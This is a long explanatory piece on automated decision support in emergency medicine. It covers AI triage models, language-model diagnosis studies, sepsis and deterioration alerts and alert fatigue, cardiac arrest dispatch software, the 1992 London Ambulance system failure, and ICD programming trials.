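With a threshold of 50%, the model's accuracy rose to 86.7%. When Nover and colleagues then added the nurse's answer as a vote, accuracy fell to 86.2%. If this held for triage in general, it would be a serious argument against letting nurses override such a model.

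The model already drew on much of the nurse's judgment, because its inputs included the nurse's notes and the ESI level the nurse had assigned, which was one of its strongest predictors. The experiment therefore found that having the nurse accept or reject the score added nothing to what the nurse had already recorded, but it did not test how the model would perform without a nurse's input.

The voting rule may also have wasted information. Admission required more than half of the votes, so if the nurse and the model had one vote each, both had to predict admission. The nurse could then cancel an admission that the model predicted but could not add one that it missed. Nurses could not express how sure they were, so a guess counted as much as a confident prediction.

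The nurses made their predictions without responding to the model's output, so they were not overriding it. If they had seen the output and always kept their own answers, the final accuracy would have been their own 81.6%. An override makes sense only for some patients, and the nurse's confidence may help identify them. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cameron and colleagues in which nurses predicted 68.9% of admissions correctly. Those nurses did worse than a simple scoring tool overall, but better than the tool when they were confident. Cameron and colleagues suggested following the tool unless the nurse is certain that it is wrong.

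### What admission leaves out

Nover and colleagues wanted to reserve hospital beds earlier, and admission is a sensible outcome to predict for that purpose. But at the 30% threshold, about four in ten of the model's predicted admissions were wrong, so a hospital that held a bed for each would often keep one empty while other patients waited.

Admission is a much weaker measure of urgency. The Mount Sinai hospitals admitted only 64.8% of level 1 patients and only 38.6% of level 2 patients. Someone with a severe allergic reaction can die within minutes if untreated, but may go home the same evening after treatment. An elderly patient with a mild infection may need a week in hospital but can safely wait an hour for a doctor. A model that ranked these two by their chance of admission would wrongly put the elderly patient first.

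Admission also depends on things other than illness, such as whether the patient has help at home and how cautious the doctor is. The Mount Sinai study did not count patients kept under observation in the emergency department as admitted, but another hospital might. A model trained on past admissions reproduces these habits and definitions. TriageGO avoids part of the problem by using critical care and emergency surgery for its two most urgent levels, but it still uses admission for the other three. Even critical care is an imperfect measure, because prompt treatment can prevent the need for it. If a nurse correctly rates a patient as urgent and staff treat the patient in time, the rating may look like a false alarm in the records.

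### Good ranking and reliable probabilities

In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI, machine learning and remote triage. They pooled four studies in which AI predicted critical illness or deterioration in adults, and found an AUC of 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

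The four studies differed widely, so the average does not apply everywhere. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that the AUC in a comparable new setting would probably be between 0.80 and 0.92. Four studies also compared AI with conventional triage on the same data, and AI had the higher AUC in each, by 0.065 to 0.120.

A high AUC means that a tool ranks patients well, but a triage tool also has to assign each patient a level. For that, its probabilities must be well calibrated, which means that among patients with a predicted risk of 5%, about 5% become critically ill. If a tool reports twice every patient's true risk, the ranking and the AUC stay the same. But if the threshold for level 2 is 5%, everyone with a true risk above 2.5% passes it, and the department may run out of beds for urgent patients. If the tool reports half the true risk, a patient needs a true risk of 10% to reach level 2,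 and critically ill people stay in the waiting room.

Ashour and El-Banna found that studies often reported calibration poorly and seldom tested models properly at other hospitals. These gaps are connected because a model can lose its calibration when used at a hospital with sicker patients or different record-keeping. One response is to build a separate version for each hospital, as TriageGO does, but each version then needs its own checks.

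The review also models how AI triage might change outcomes per 10,000 visits, projecting 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more patients wrongly moved up to a more urgent level. If the two low figures correspond to each other, and the two high figures do too, a department would accept three or four false escalations for each additional critically ill patient it found. A department with 200 patients a day would find one more such patient every one to four days and make one or two extra false escalations a day.

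Most departments could probably manage that, but these numbers are projections that depend on assumed thresholds and on how common critical illness is. The trade-off is also not inevitable. At the TriageGO hospitals, nurses detected more critically ill patients while rating fewer people as urgent. A tool that ranks patients better can reduce both kinds of error, and setting its threshold then means deciding which kind matters more.

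Ashour and El-Banna conclude that a good AUC does not show that a model improves patients' outcomes or is ready for clinical use. Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, likewise found that these systems' effects on nurses' work and patients' outcomes remain poorly defined. Most of these studies ran a model on old records, with complete data, no patients waiting and no nurse deciding whether to believe the model.

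### Language models in triage

TriageGO and similar tools need data in fixed fields. A large language model can also process a nurse's free-text notes, and a hospital can use one without training it on its own patients. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco tested such a model on the anonymized records of 251,000 emergency visits. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) reports that the model was about as good as a physician at identifying which patients needed treatment first.

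Results vary widely between models. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the triage levels that nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 assigned to about 1,500 patients with those assigned by physicians. Agreement with the physicians was 76.1% for ChatGPT, 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for Grok. A hospital therefore has to test the exact model it plans to use rather than rely on results for language models in general. Nurse error is only one possible explanation for the nurses' low figure, since triage scales leave room for judgment and a nurse who disagrees with a physician may sometimes be right.

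*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes a test closer to real use, at King Saud Medical City in Riyadh. An emergency physician triaged each patient as usual, and a research assistant then entered the same information into ChatGPT, which used GPT-4. If the two disagreed, a senior consultant assessed the case without knowing either answer. The design was safe for patients because the software's answer came after the physician's decision. But the consultant never assessed cases on which the two agreed, so if both underestimated a patient's illness, the error was not counted. Having the consultant assess a random sample of those cases would have shown how often this happened.

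### The Harvard emergency-room study

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the best-known recent test. In one part, OpenAI's o1 model and two doctors each listed the most likely diagnoses for 76 emergency room patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, based on what the patients' records showed at triage. The model's list included the correct diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the doctors, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

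Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports that when more information was available, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's advantage was thus largest when information was most limited, as it is for a triage nurse.

To make the comparison fair, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version with 79 patients, used software to put all the answers into the same format, with at most five diagnoses each. Two other doctors then scored the answers without knowing the source. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI, these doctors answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

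Despite the headlines, this experiment tested diagnosis rather than triage. The model did not assign urgency levels, and the information it received already included the level the nurse had chosen, along with the nurse's notes. In the earlier version, all the patients were ill enough to be admitted to a general ward or intensive care, so the experiment could not show whether the model would separate them from the many people who can safely wait or go home. The two doctors it was compared with were specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine.

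A correct diagnosis helps at triage but is often unnecessary. A nurse who sees a patient struggling to breathe can assign level 1 without knowing whether the cause is asthma, pneumonia or a blood clot. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency decisions often concern triage, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, criticized the press release for claiming that AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions".

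The o1 model dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the same records. But they would still lack any information that nobody had written down. In an interview with Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the study's lead authors, gives the example of hearing hesitation in a patient's voice. He and his colleagues call for trials with live patients.

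### Software that decides only some cases

A triage model does not have to assign a level to every patient. In *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, Bontrup (2026) tested 16 models for symptom-checking apps, where people describe their own symptoms at home. The models assign a probability to each of a fixed set of triage categories, so their output is easier to evaluate than a chatbot's free text. The best models chose the correct category in 72.1% of 233 invented cases. In 10,000 real cases, the best agreement with an existing triage algorithm was only 56.1%.

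The models were more promising when they only had to recognize emergencies. Given basic user information, the main complaint and answers about warning signs, the best model reached an AUC of 0.87. If the developers accepted a 5% error margin, it could classify about half of the users as emergencies or non-emergencies, and the others would continue with the full set of questions. Bontrup concludes that such models should shorten assessments rather than replace the existing triage software. Even a 5% error margin could be too high if many of the errors are missed emergencies.

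Rodman suggests using language models to check for cases where a doctor may be going wrong. In triage, this would reverse the usual order. The nurse would assign a level first, and the software would respond only if it estimated a much higher risk. This would add no time for most patients, and the nurse's first judgment would be free of automation bias. This approach would also protect against undertriage without encouraging nurses to downgrade anyone.

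## Alerts to hospital staff and emergency call-takers

An alert interrupts someone who is busy with something else, whereas a triage score reaches a nurse who is already about to triage the patient. An alert therefore helps only if the person who receives it notices it, takes it seriously and has time to act.

### From a measurement to a response

Many hospitals run software that recalculates patients' risks throughout the day. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (2026) describes one such tool, the Epic Deterioration Index, which updates its scores every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. When a score passes a threshold, the software sends a message.

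In this invented example, the alert threshold is 60. At 14:10 a nurse records a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and at 14:15 the patient's score rises from 35 to 64. The nurse reads the alert at 14:25, examines the patient and calls a doctor, who orders antibiotics at 15:00. Of the 50 minutes between the nurse's readings and the order, 45 pass after the software has updated the score, while staff are responding.

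If the nurse is with another patient and has not responded by 14:30, the system should alert a second nurse. If nobody has responded by 14:45, it should alert the rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to patients whose condition is getting worse. Without this escalation, a patient can go untreated because one message was not read.

Hospitals send alerts to different staff. Two emergency departments in San Diego send sepsis alerts to nurses because a doctor there may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and would see the alert only after opening the right patient's chart (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). The 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals in New Jersey send their most serious alerts straight to rapid response teams. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a procedure in which the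 nurse calls the rapid response team and confers with the senior doctor if the patient is actively deteriorating. If there is only a concern, the nurse informs the doctor on call and the bedside nurse. Either way, the patient goes on a list for extra checks over the next 24 hours.

### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition for whom a system raises an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without it for whom the system raises none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) have sepsis, and a system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The system raises alerts for 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and false alerts for 98 of the other 980. Staff therefore see 114 alerts, of which only 16, about one in seven, are correct.

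| Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Right alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% | 95% | 90% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 2% | 80% | 98% | 16 | 20 | 45% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

Detecting more of the patients who have sepsis barely raises the share of alerts that are correct, because most alerts come from the much larger group without sepsis. Higher specificity raises that share considerably, as does using the system where sepsis is more common.

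An alert that is wrong six times out of seven can still be useful. In the first row, the risk of sepsis is 14% for patients with an alert and below 0.5% for those without one. A nurse therefore has good reason to spend two minutes with each flagged patient, but giving all 114 of them strong antibiotics would be a bad idea. The number of false alerts a hospital can accept depends on what it asks staff to do in response to each alert.

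The example also counts each patient once, but a system that updates its scores every 15 minutes has 96 chances a day to raise a false alert about the same patient.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by too many alerts, especially false or unimportant ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* distinguishes a change in behavior (overriding more alerts) from a change in thinking (responding out of habit instead of considering each case). When one alert in seven is right, dismissing them all without looking is correct six times out of seven, so the habit forms easily. In a study of British nurses cited in the review, those who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10.

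Many of the measured override rates come from warnings about prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. The first paper also describes a large teaching hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review judged clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

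A high override rate can have causes other than alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an alert may repeat an earlier one, arrive at a bad moment or concern a known exception. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in primary care patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of them, but for 650 of the 742 overrides they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. In those cases they had postponed the decision, which is acceptable for long-term blood pressure treatment but much less so for sepsis.

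### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis has become the main test case for hospital alerts because early treatment can save lives and the early signs are easy to miss. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The published counts imply that about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and clinicians had already given most of those patients timely antibiotics. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics, and staff would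 have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic relied on billing codes, which he considers an imprecise definition of sepsis, though he says its analysis was not wrong. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success in identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. Clinicians order that test when they already suspect an infection, so the model had largely been detecting their suspicions. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

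Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The second version outperformed the first at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92.

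The researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. These thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Because the same patients kept triggering alerts, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number but could hide a sudden deterioration.

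For the cases the model caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on a suspected infection, depending on the health system, which is ample time for an examination. But the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis before it could produce one. Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and did not test whether its alerts saved lives.

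### TREWS and the clinicians who responded

Clinicians have responded much better to TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University. It accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis, which reduces false alerts. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it caught 82% of sepsis cases in 469,419 visits to five hospitals and raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. Nobody entered an evaluation for the remaining 11%, about 3,500 alerts, which is a good reason to escalate unanswered alerts automatically.

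The main study of patient outcomes with TREWS appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. A companion study found that clinicians ordered antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner for patients whose alerts they confirmed promptly.

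TREWS had flagged every patient in this comparison, and the study compared those whose clinicians responded promptly with those whose clinicians responded late or not at all. Differences between the clinicians may therefore explain part of the benefit. Suppose that 12% of sepsis patients die under attentive doctors and 16% under overstretched ones, with or without an alert. If attentive doctors are more likely to respond promptly, mortality will be lower among patients who received a prompt response, even though the alerts made no difference. The researchers could adjust for how ill each patient was, but could not easily adjust for how attentive or busy each doctor was.

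### Studies that count every patient

Researchers can avoid this problem by counting all patients, whether or not anyone responded to their alerts, as Boussina and colleagues did for COMPOSER, the system in San Diego. COMPOSER labels a case indeterminate if the patient's data differ too much from the data used to develop it, which reduces false alerts.

SCREEN, a 2025 trial summarized by Critical Care Reviews, used a simple rule instead of machine learning to alert staff in five Saudi hospitals. An alert appeared if a patient had two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. The alerts were hidden in all wards at first, and the researchers randomized the order in which wards began showing them to staff.

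| System | Comparison | Alerts and response | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER (Boussina and colleagues) | Before and after, 6,217 patients with sepsis | 1.65 alerts per nurse per month; for about 55%, the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately | 9.5% after, compared with 11.4% predicted without alerts |
| Epic Deterioration Index (Rutgers Health) | Before and after, 23,132 high-risk patients | Staff called rapid response teams in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3% | 18.6% after, 23.1% before |
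| SCREEN (Critical Care Reviews) | Randomized by ward, 60,055 patients | A median of 3 alerts per flagged patient; nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients | 3.2% with visible alerts, 3.1% without; 15% lower risk after adjustment |

Mortality fell by 0.8 percentage points after COMPOSER was introduced, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The other 1.1 points of the reported reduction come from a statistical model, which predicted that mortality would have risen without the system. The improvement was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

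In New Jersey, the odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjusting for differences between the patients. The hospitals had also trained their staff, and the researchers credit the whole program rather than the score alone.

SCREEN has the strongest design of the three but the most puzzling result. Mortality was nearly the same with and without visible alerts, and the benefit appeared only after adjustment. Some adjustment was necessary because more wards had alerts as the COVID pandemic went on, and patients in the alert group were more than twice as likely to have COVID on admission. But the conclusion depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic. The trial also found possible harm from extra treatment. New dialysis was more common with alerts (4.5% compared with 3.6%), as were infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that can spread after antibiotic use.

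Another randomized trial, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, found a clearer benefit. NEJM Journal Watch reports that mortality was 0.55% in units with an early warning system based on nurses' records and 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Nurses tend to check and document a patient more often when they are worried, so their records reflect a judgment that vital signs alone do not. The first Epic model also picked up clinicians' suspicions, but it mostly alerted them to what they already suspected. A system based on nurses' records can bring a nurse's concern to a doctor who has not yet noticed anything wrong.

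Sending alerts to the right person can partly make up for a weak model. In a randomized study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, one hospital combined Epic's sepsis score with an automatic message to a pharmacist. With this system, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and patients spent a median of 24.1 rather than 22.5 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital. In a Thai trial, an alert based on machine learning shortened the median time to antibiotics only from 50 to 46 minutes, probably because the hospital already gave antibiotics quickly.

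Less rigorous studies also report favorable results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but pooling cannot remove biases that the studies share. In *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), mortality at one health system was 1.21% after clinicians could see Epic's sepsis scores, compared with an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, which is some evidence against overtreatment. But a one-third reduction in all hospital deaths is very large for one alert, and sepsis itself was less common in that period, so the patients may have been healthier.

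### Stroke alerts

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can often remove it, but brain tissue dies while they prepare. Software can check the patient's CT scan for a blockage and message the whole stroke team's phones while a radiologist reads the scan as usual. In a trial published in 2023, four stroke centers in Houston switched on such a system in random order. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by about 11 minutes. The trial was too small to establish whether patients recovered better.

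Automatic alerts suit stroke better than sepsis. Doctors order the scans only when they suspect a stroke, so blocked arteries are much more common among the scans than sepsis is on a ward, and a larger share of the alerts should be right. The response is also clearer, because the team can look at the image and prepare for one procedure. The main danger is a blockage that the software misses. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) warns that such misses can create false reassurance, so radiologists must not lower the priority of scans without an alert.

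### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, brain damage begins within minutes, often before an ambulance can arrive. The dispatcher has to recognize the cardiac arrest from the caller's description and explain how to press on the patient's chest (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR). *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025) reports that dispatchers miss up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the initial call. For example, a caller may mistake gasping for breathing.

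Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that transcribed calls in Copenhagen and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 involved a cardiac arrest.

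| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognized | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The small difference in the second row causes the large one in the third, because more than 99% of calls did not involve a cardiac arrest.

When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, the researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, taking about 1.7 minutes in both groups. They gave CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it. The differences in recognition and CPR instructions were not statistically significant.

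The trial left little room for improvement, which partly explains the result. It included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognized 90.5% of those cardiac arrests by themselves, far more than the 77.5% they recognized across all calls. Many of the arrests that were easy for the software to detect were evidently also easy for dispatchers. Even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points, yet the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10. The results are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in recognition to an increase of about seven points.

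Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, since more than four out of five were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the software gave no explanation, so a dispatcher could not see which of the caller's words had triggered an alert. In 22 calls, the dispatcher did not recognize the cardiac arrest despite a correct alert. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more.

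The alerts did not make dispatchers faster either. On average, dispatchers recognized a cardiac arrest 20 seconds after the software flagged it when they saw the alert, and 22 seconds after when the system hid it, so most probably kept questioning the caller until they were convinced.

If the dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests over the 16 months. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency responses, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional cardiac arrest recognized, or about three a day for a city region of 1.8 million people. The extra responses seem acceptable if enough ambulances are free, but much less so when every crew is busy. The city could send the ambulance automatically while the dispatcher continued to ask whether the patient was breathing, so that a false alert would not lead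 to needless CPR.

The software was unavailable for a quarter of the calls because its servers were too small. If dispatchers come to rely on such a system, they need to know when it is off, or they may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient's heart is beating.

Newer work has added little to this trial. The 2025 resuscitation review still describes such software as having clear potential, but it draws on an analysis of 108,607 recorded Copenhagen calls. Blomberg and colleagues found nearly the same sensitivity on live calls (85.0%) as in their earlier study of recordings (84.1%), so the main open questions are now whether dispatchers who use the software start CPR sooner and whether more patients survive.

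### Ambulance priority and dispatch

After a call-taker questions the caller, software commonly uses the answers to assign a priority and recommend an ambulance. A cardiac arrest gets the fastest response, while someone with a minor injury may wait or get advice by phone.

Sending the nearest ambulance can be a mistake. Suppose ambulance A is 4 minutes from a patient with a broken wrist, and ambulance B is 9 minutes away. If A goes and someone else in its district has a cardiac arrest two minutes later, B may need 12 minutes to get there. It would have been better to send B to the first patient, who could safely have waited another five minutes. Software can account for this risk, but a dispatcher may know about a problem that isn't in the software's data, such as a blocked road, and should be able to override it.

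Automatic dispatch also depends on accurate data about where ambulances are and what they are doing. On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began using a system that chose ambulances and sent them out with little human involvement. Crews sometimes pressed the wrong buttons, and radio messages did not always get through, so the system's records became inaccurate. The system sent some ambulances from too far away and sometimes sent more than one to the same patient.

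Every inconsistency produced a message for the control room staff. Messages soon arrived faster than anyone could read them, and important ones scrolled off the screen. Patients who were still waiting called again, which added to the load. Staff could not easily fall back on their own knowledge of the city because the service had reorganized the control room around the computer.

The next day, the service returned to a partly manual method. On 4 November the remaining software stopped working because a small programming error had gradually used up the server's memory. The backup did not take over, and staff went back to paper. Newspapers reported 20 to 30 deaths, which the official inquiry did not confirm. The first failure was hard to contain because delays and errors led to more calls and messages, adding to the staff's workload just as they needed time to intervene.

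### AI on emergency and non-emergency lines

In 2026, people generally still answer calls to emergency numbers such as 911 and 112. AI helps them by transcribing and summarizing calls, translating for callers who speak another language and flagging calls that may be urgent. Even a supporting tool can affect the outcome, since a mistranslated answer to "Is she breathing?" could change the ambulance's priority. Ashiq and colleagues argue that language models should not make decisions on their own in emergency care. EU law treats software that sets priorities for emergency calls as high-risk.

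AI can handle entire calls on non-emergency lines. By 2025, more than a dozen US dispatch centers used a voice assistant from the company Aurelian to take reports of problems such as noise and illegal parking. It transfers the call to a person if it detects an emergency. The same staff often answer both emergency and non-emergency lines, so the assistant can leave them more time for emergencies.

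Some people with an emergency call the non-emergency number. Suppose an automated assistant answers 400 calls a day on a center's non-emergency line, and 1% of them are really emergencies. If the assistant recognizes 95% of those four calls, it misses one about every five days. If it also transfers 10% of the other calls, staff receive about 40 unnecessary transfers a day, and only one transfer in eleven concerns an emergency. The assistant still handles about 356 calls by itself. The center should have it transfer callers even when there is only a slight sign of danger, because a needless transfer may take up a minute of a call-taker's time, while a missed emergency can be fatal.

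## Medical devices that act without waiting for approval

The software in Copenhagen left the decision to a dispatcher, but an implanted defibrillator acts without waiting for approval. It can detect a deadly heart rhythm and end it with an electric shock in under half a minute. A doctor approves these shocks in advance by implanting the device and setting the conditions under which it acts.

### Why doctors authorize some treatment in advance

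In ventricular fibrillation (VF), the heart's main pumping chambers, the ventricles, quiver instead of contracting. Blood stops flowing, and the patient loses consciousness within seconds. A shock can restore a normal rhythm if it comes quickly. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, cite an 85% success rate for shocks given in the first minute and a drop in survival of about 10 percentage points for each further minute.

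If a doctor had to approve each shock from a defibrillator, the shock would usually come too late, because the patient may be asleep or alone. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator*, a 2004 review, compares authorizing the device in advance to prescribing a drug, in that the doctor decides in which circumstances the device will act, and how.

The implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin, usually with a wire (lead) running through a vein into the heart. A surgeon at Johns Hopkins implanted the first in 1980, and it had no adjustable settings. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) reports that three trials in patients who had already had a dangerous abnormal heart rhythm (arrhythmia) together showed 28% lower mortality with an ICD than with drugs.

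### From heart signal to shock

The ICD measures the time between heartbeats. On the Aurora, a recent model, the standard setting for detecting VF requires 30 of the last 40 intervals to be shorter than 320 milliseconds, which corresponds to a rate above 188 beats a minute (Boersma, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*). At 200 beats a minute, or one beat every 300 milliseconds, 30 beats take 9 seconds.

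A fast pulse can also come from exercise or from atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers that an ICD is not meant to treat with a shock. ICDs therefore use other clues, such as the shape of the heart's electrical signal, how regular the beats are and whether the rate rose suddenly or gradually.

If the rhythm is ventricular tachycardia (VT), which is fast but still organized, the device can first try pacing, a burst of small, painless impulses that ends about three-quarters of such episodes. Otherwise it charges for several seconds, checks the rhythm again and gives the shock.

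The last check spares patients a shock if they have recovered in the meantime, but it can also cancel a shock they need. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a 66-year-old man whose ICD had ended VF with a single shock. Two months later he collapsed again. The device detected VF 13.4 seconds into its recording and finished charging at 21.8 seconds. But the signal had become so weak that the device missed many of the beats, and at 22.4 seconds it classified the rhythm as normal and cancelled the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage.

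Some newer ICDs have a backup that searches for weak signals. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (2026) describes a patient whose ICD made a similar error. The backup corrected it, and the patient received a shock 24 seconds after VF began.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

Doctors used to set implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) to act at fairly low heart rates and after short waits. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that doctors accepted more inappropriate shocks because they believed fast treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested this belief in MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who were at high risk but had not yet had a dangerous arrhythmia to one of three kinds of programming, and followed them for an average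 of 1.4 years.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 beats a minute | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Record only | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200–249 beats a minute | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |
| Patients with inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
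| Patients with appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Deaths | 34 (6.6%) | 16 (3.2%) | 21 (4.3%) |

Treatment here means pacing or a shock, and it is inappropriate if the patient has no ventricular arrhythmia. Compared with conventional programming, high-rate programming reduced the risk of inappropriate treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. The reduction in deaths with delayed programming was not quite statistically significant.

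Appropriate treatment also became much rarer, yet patients did not do worse. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), this suggests that many slower arrhythmias stop by themselves. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 16 of every 22 patients treated "appropriately" under conventional programming would have been fine had the device waited. Choosing the settings that correctly treated the most arrhythmias would have meant choosing those of the group with the most deaths. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions*, a 2026 article about wearable defibrillators, likewise argues that ending an arrhythmia does not prove that the patient would otherwise have died.

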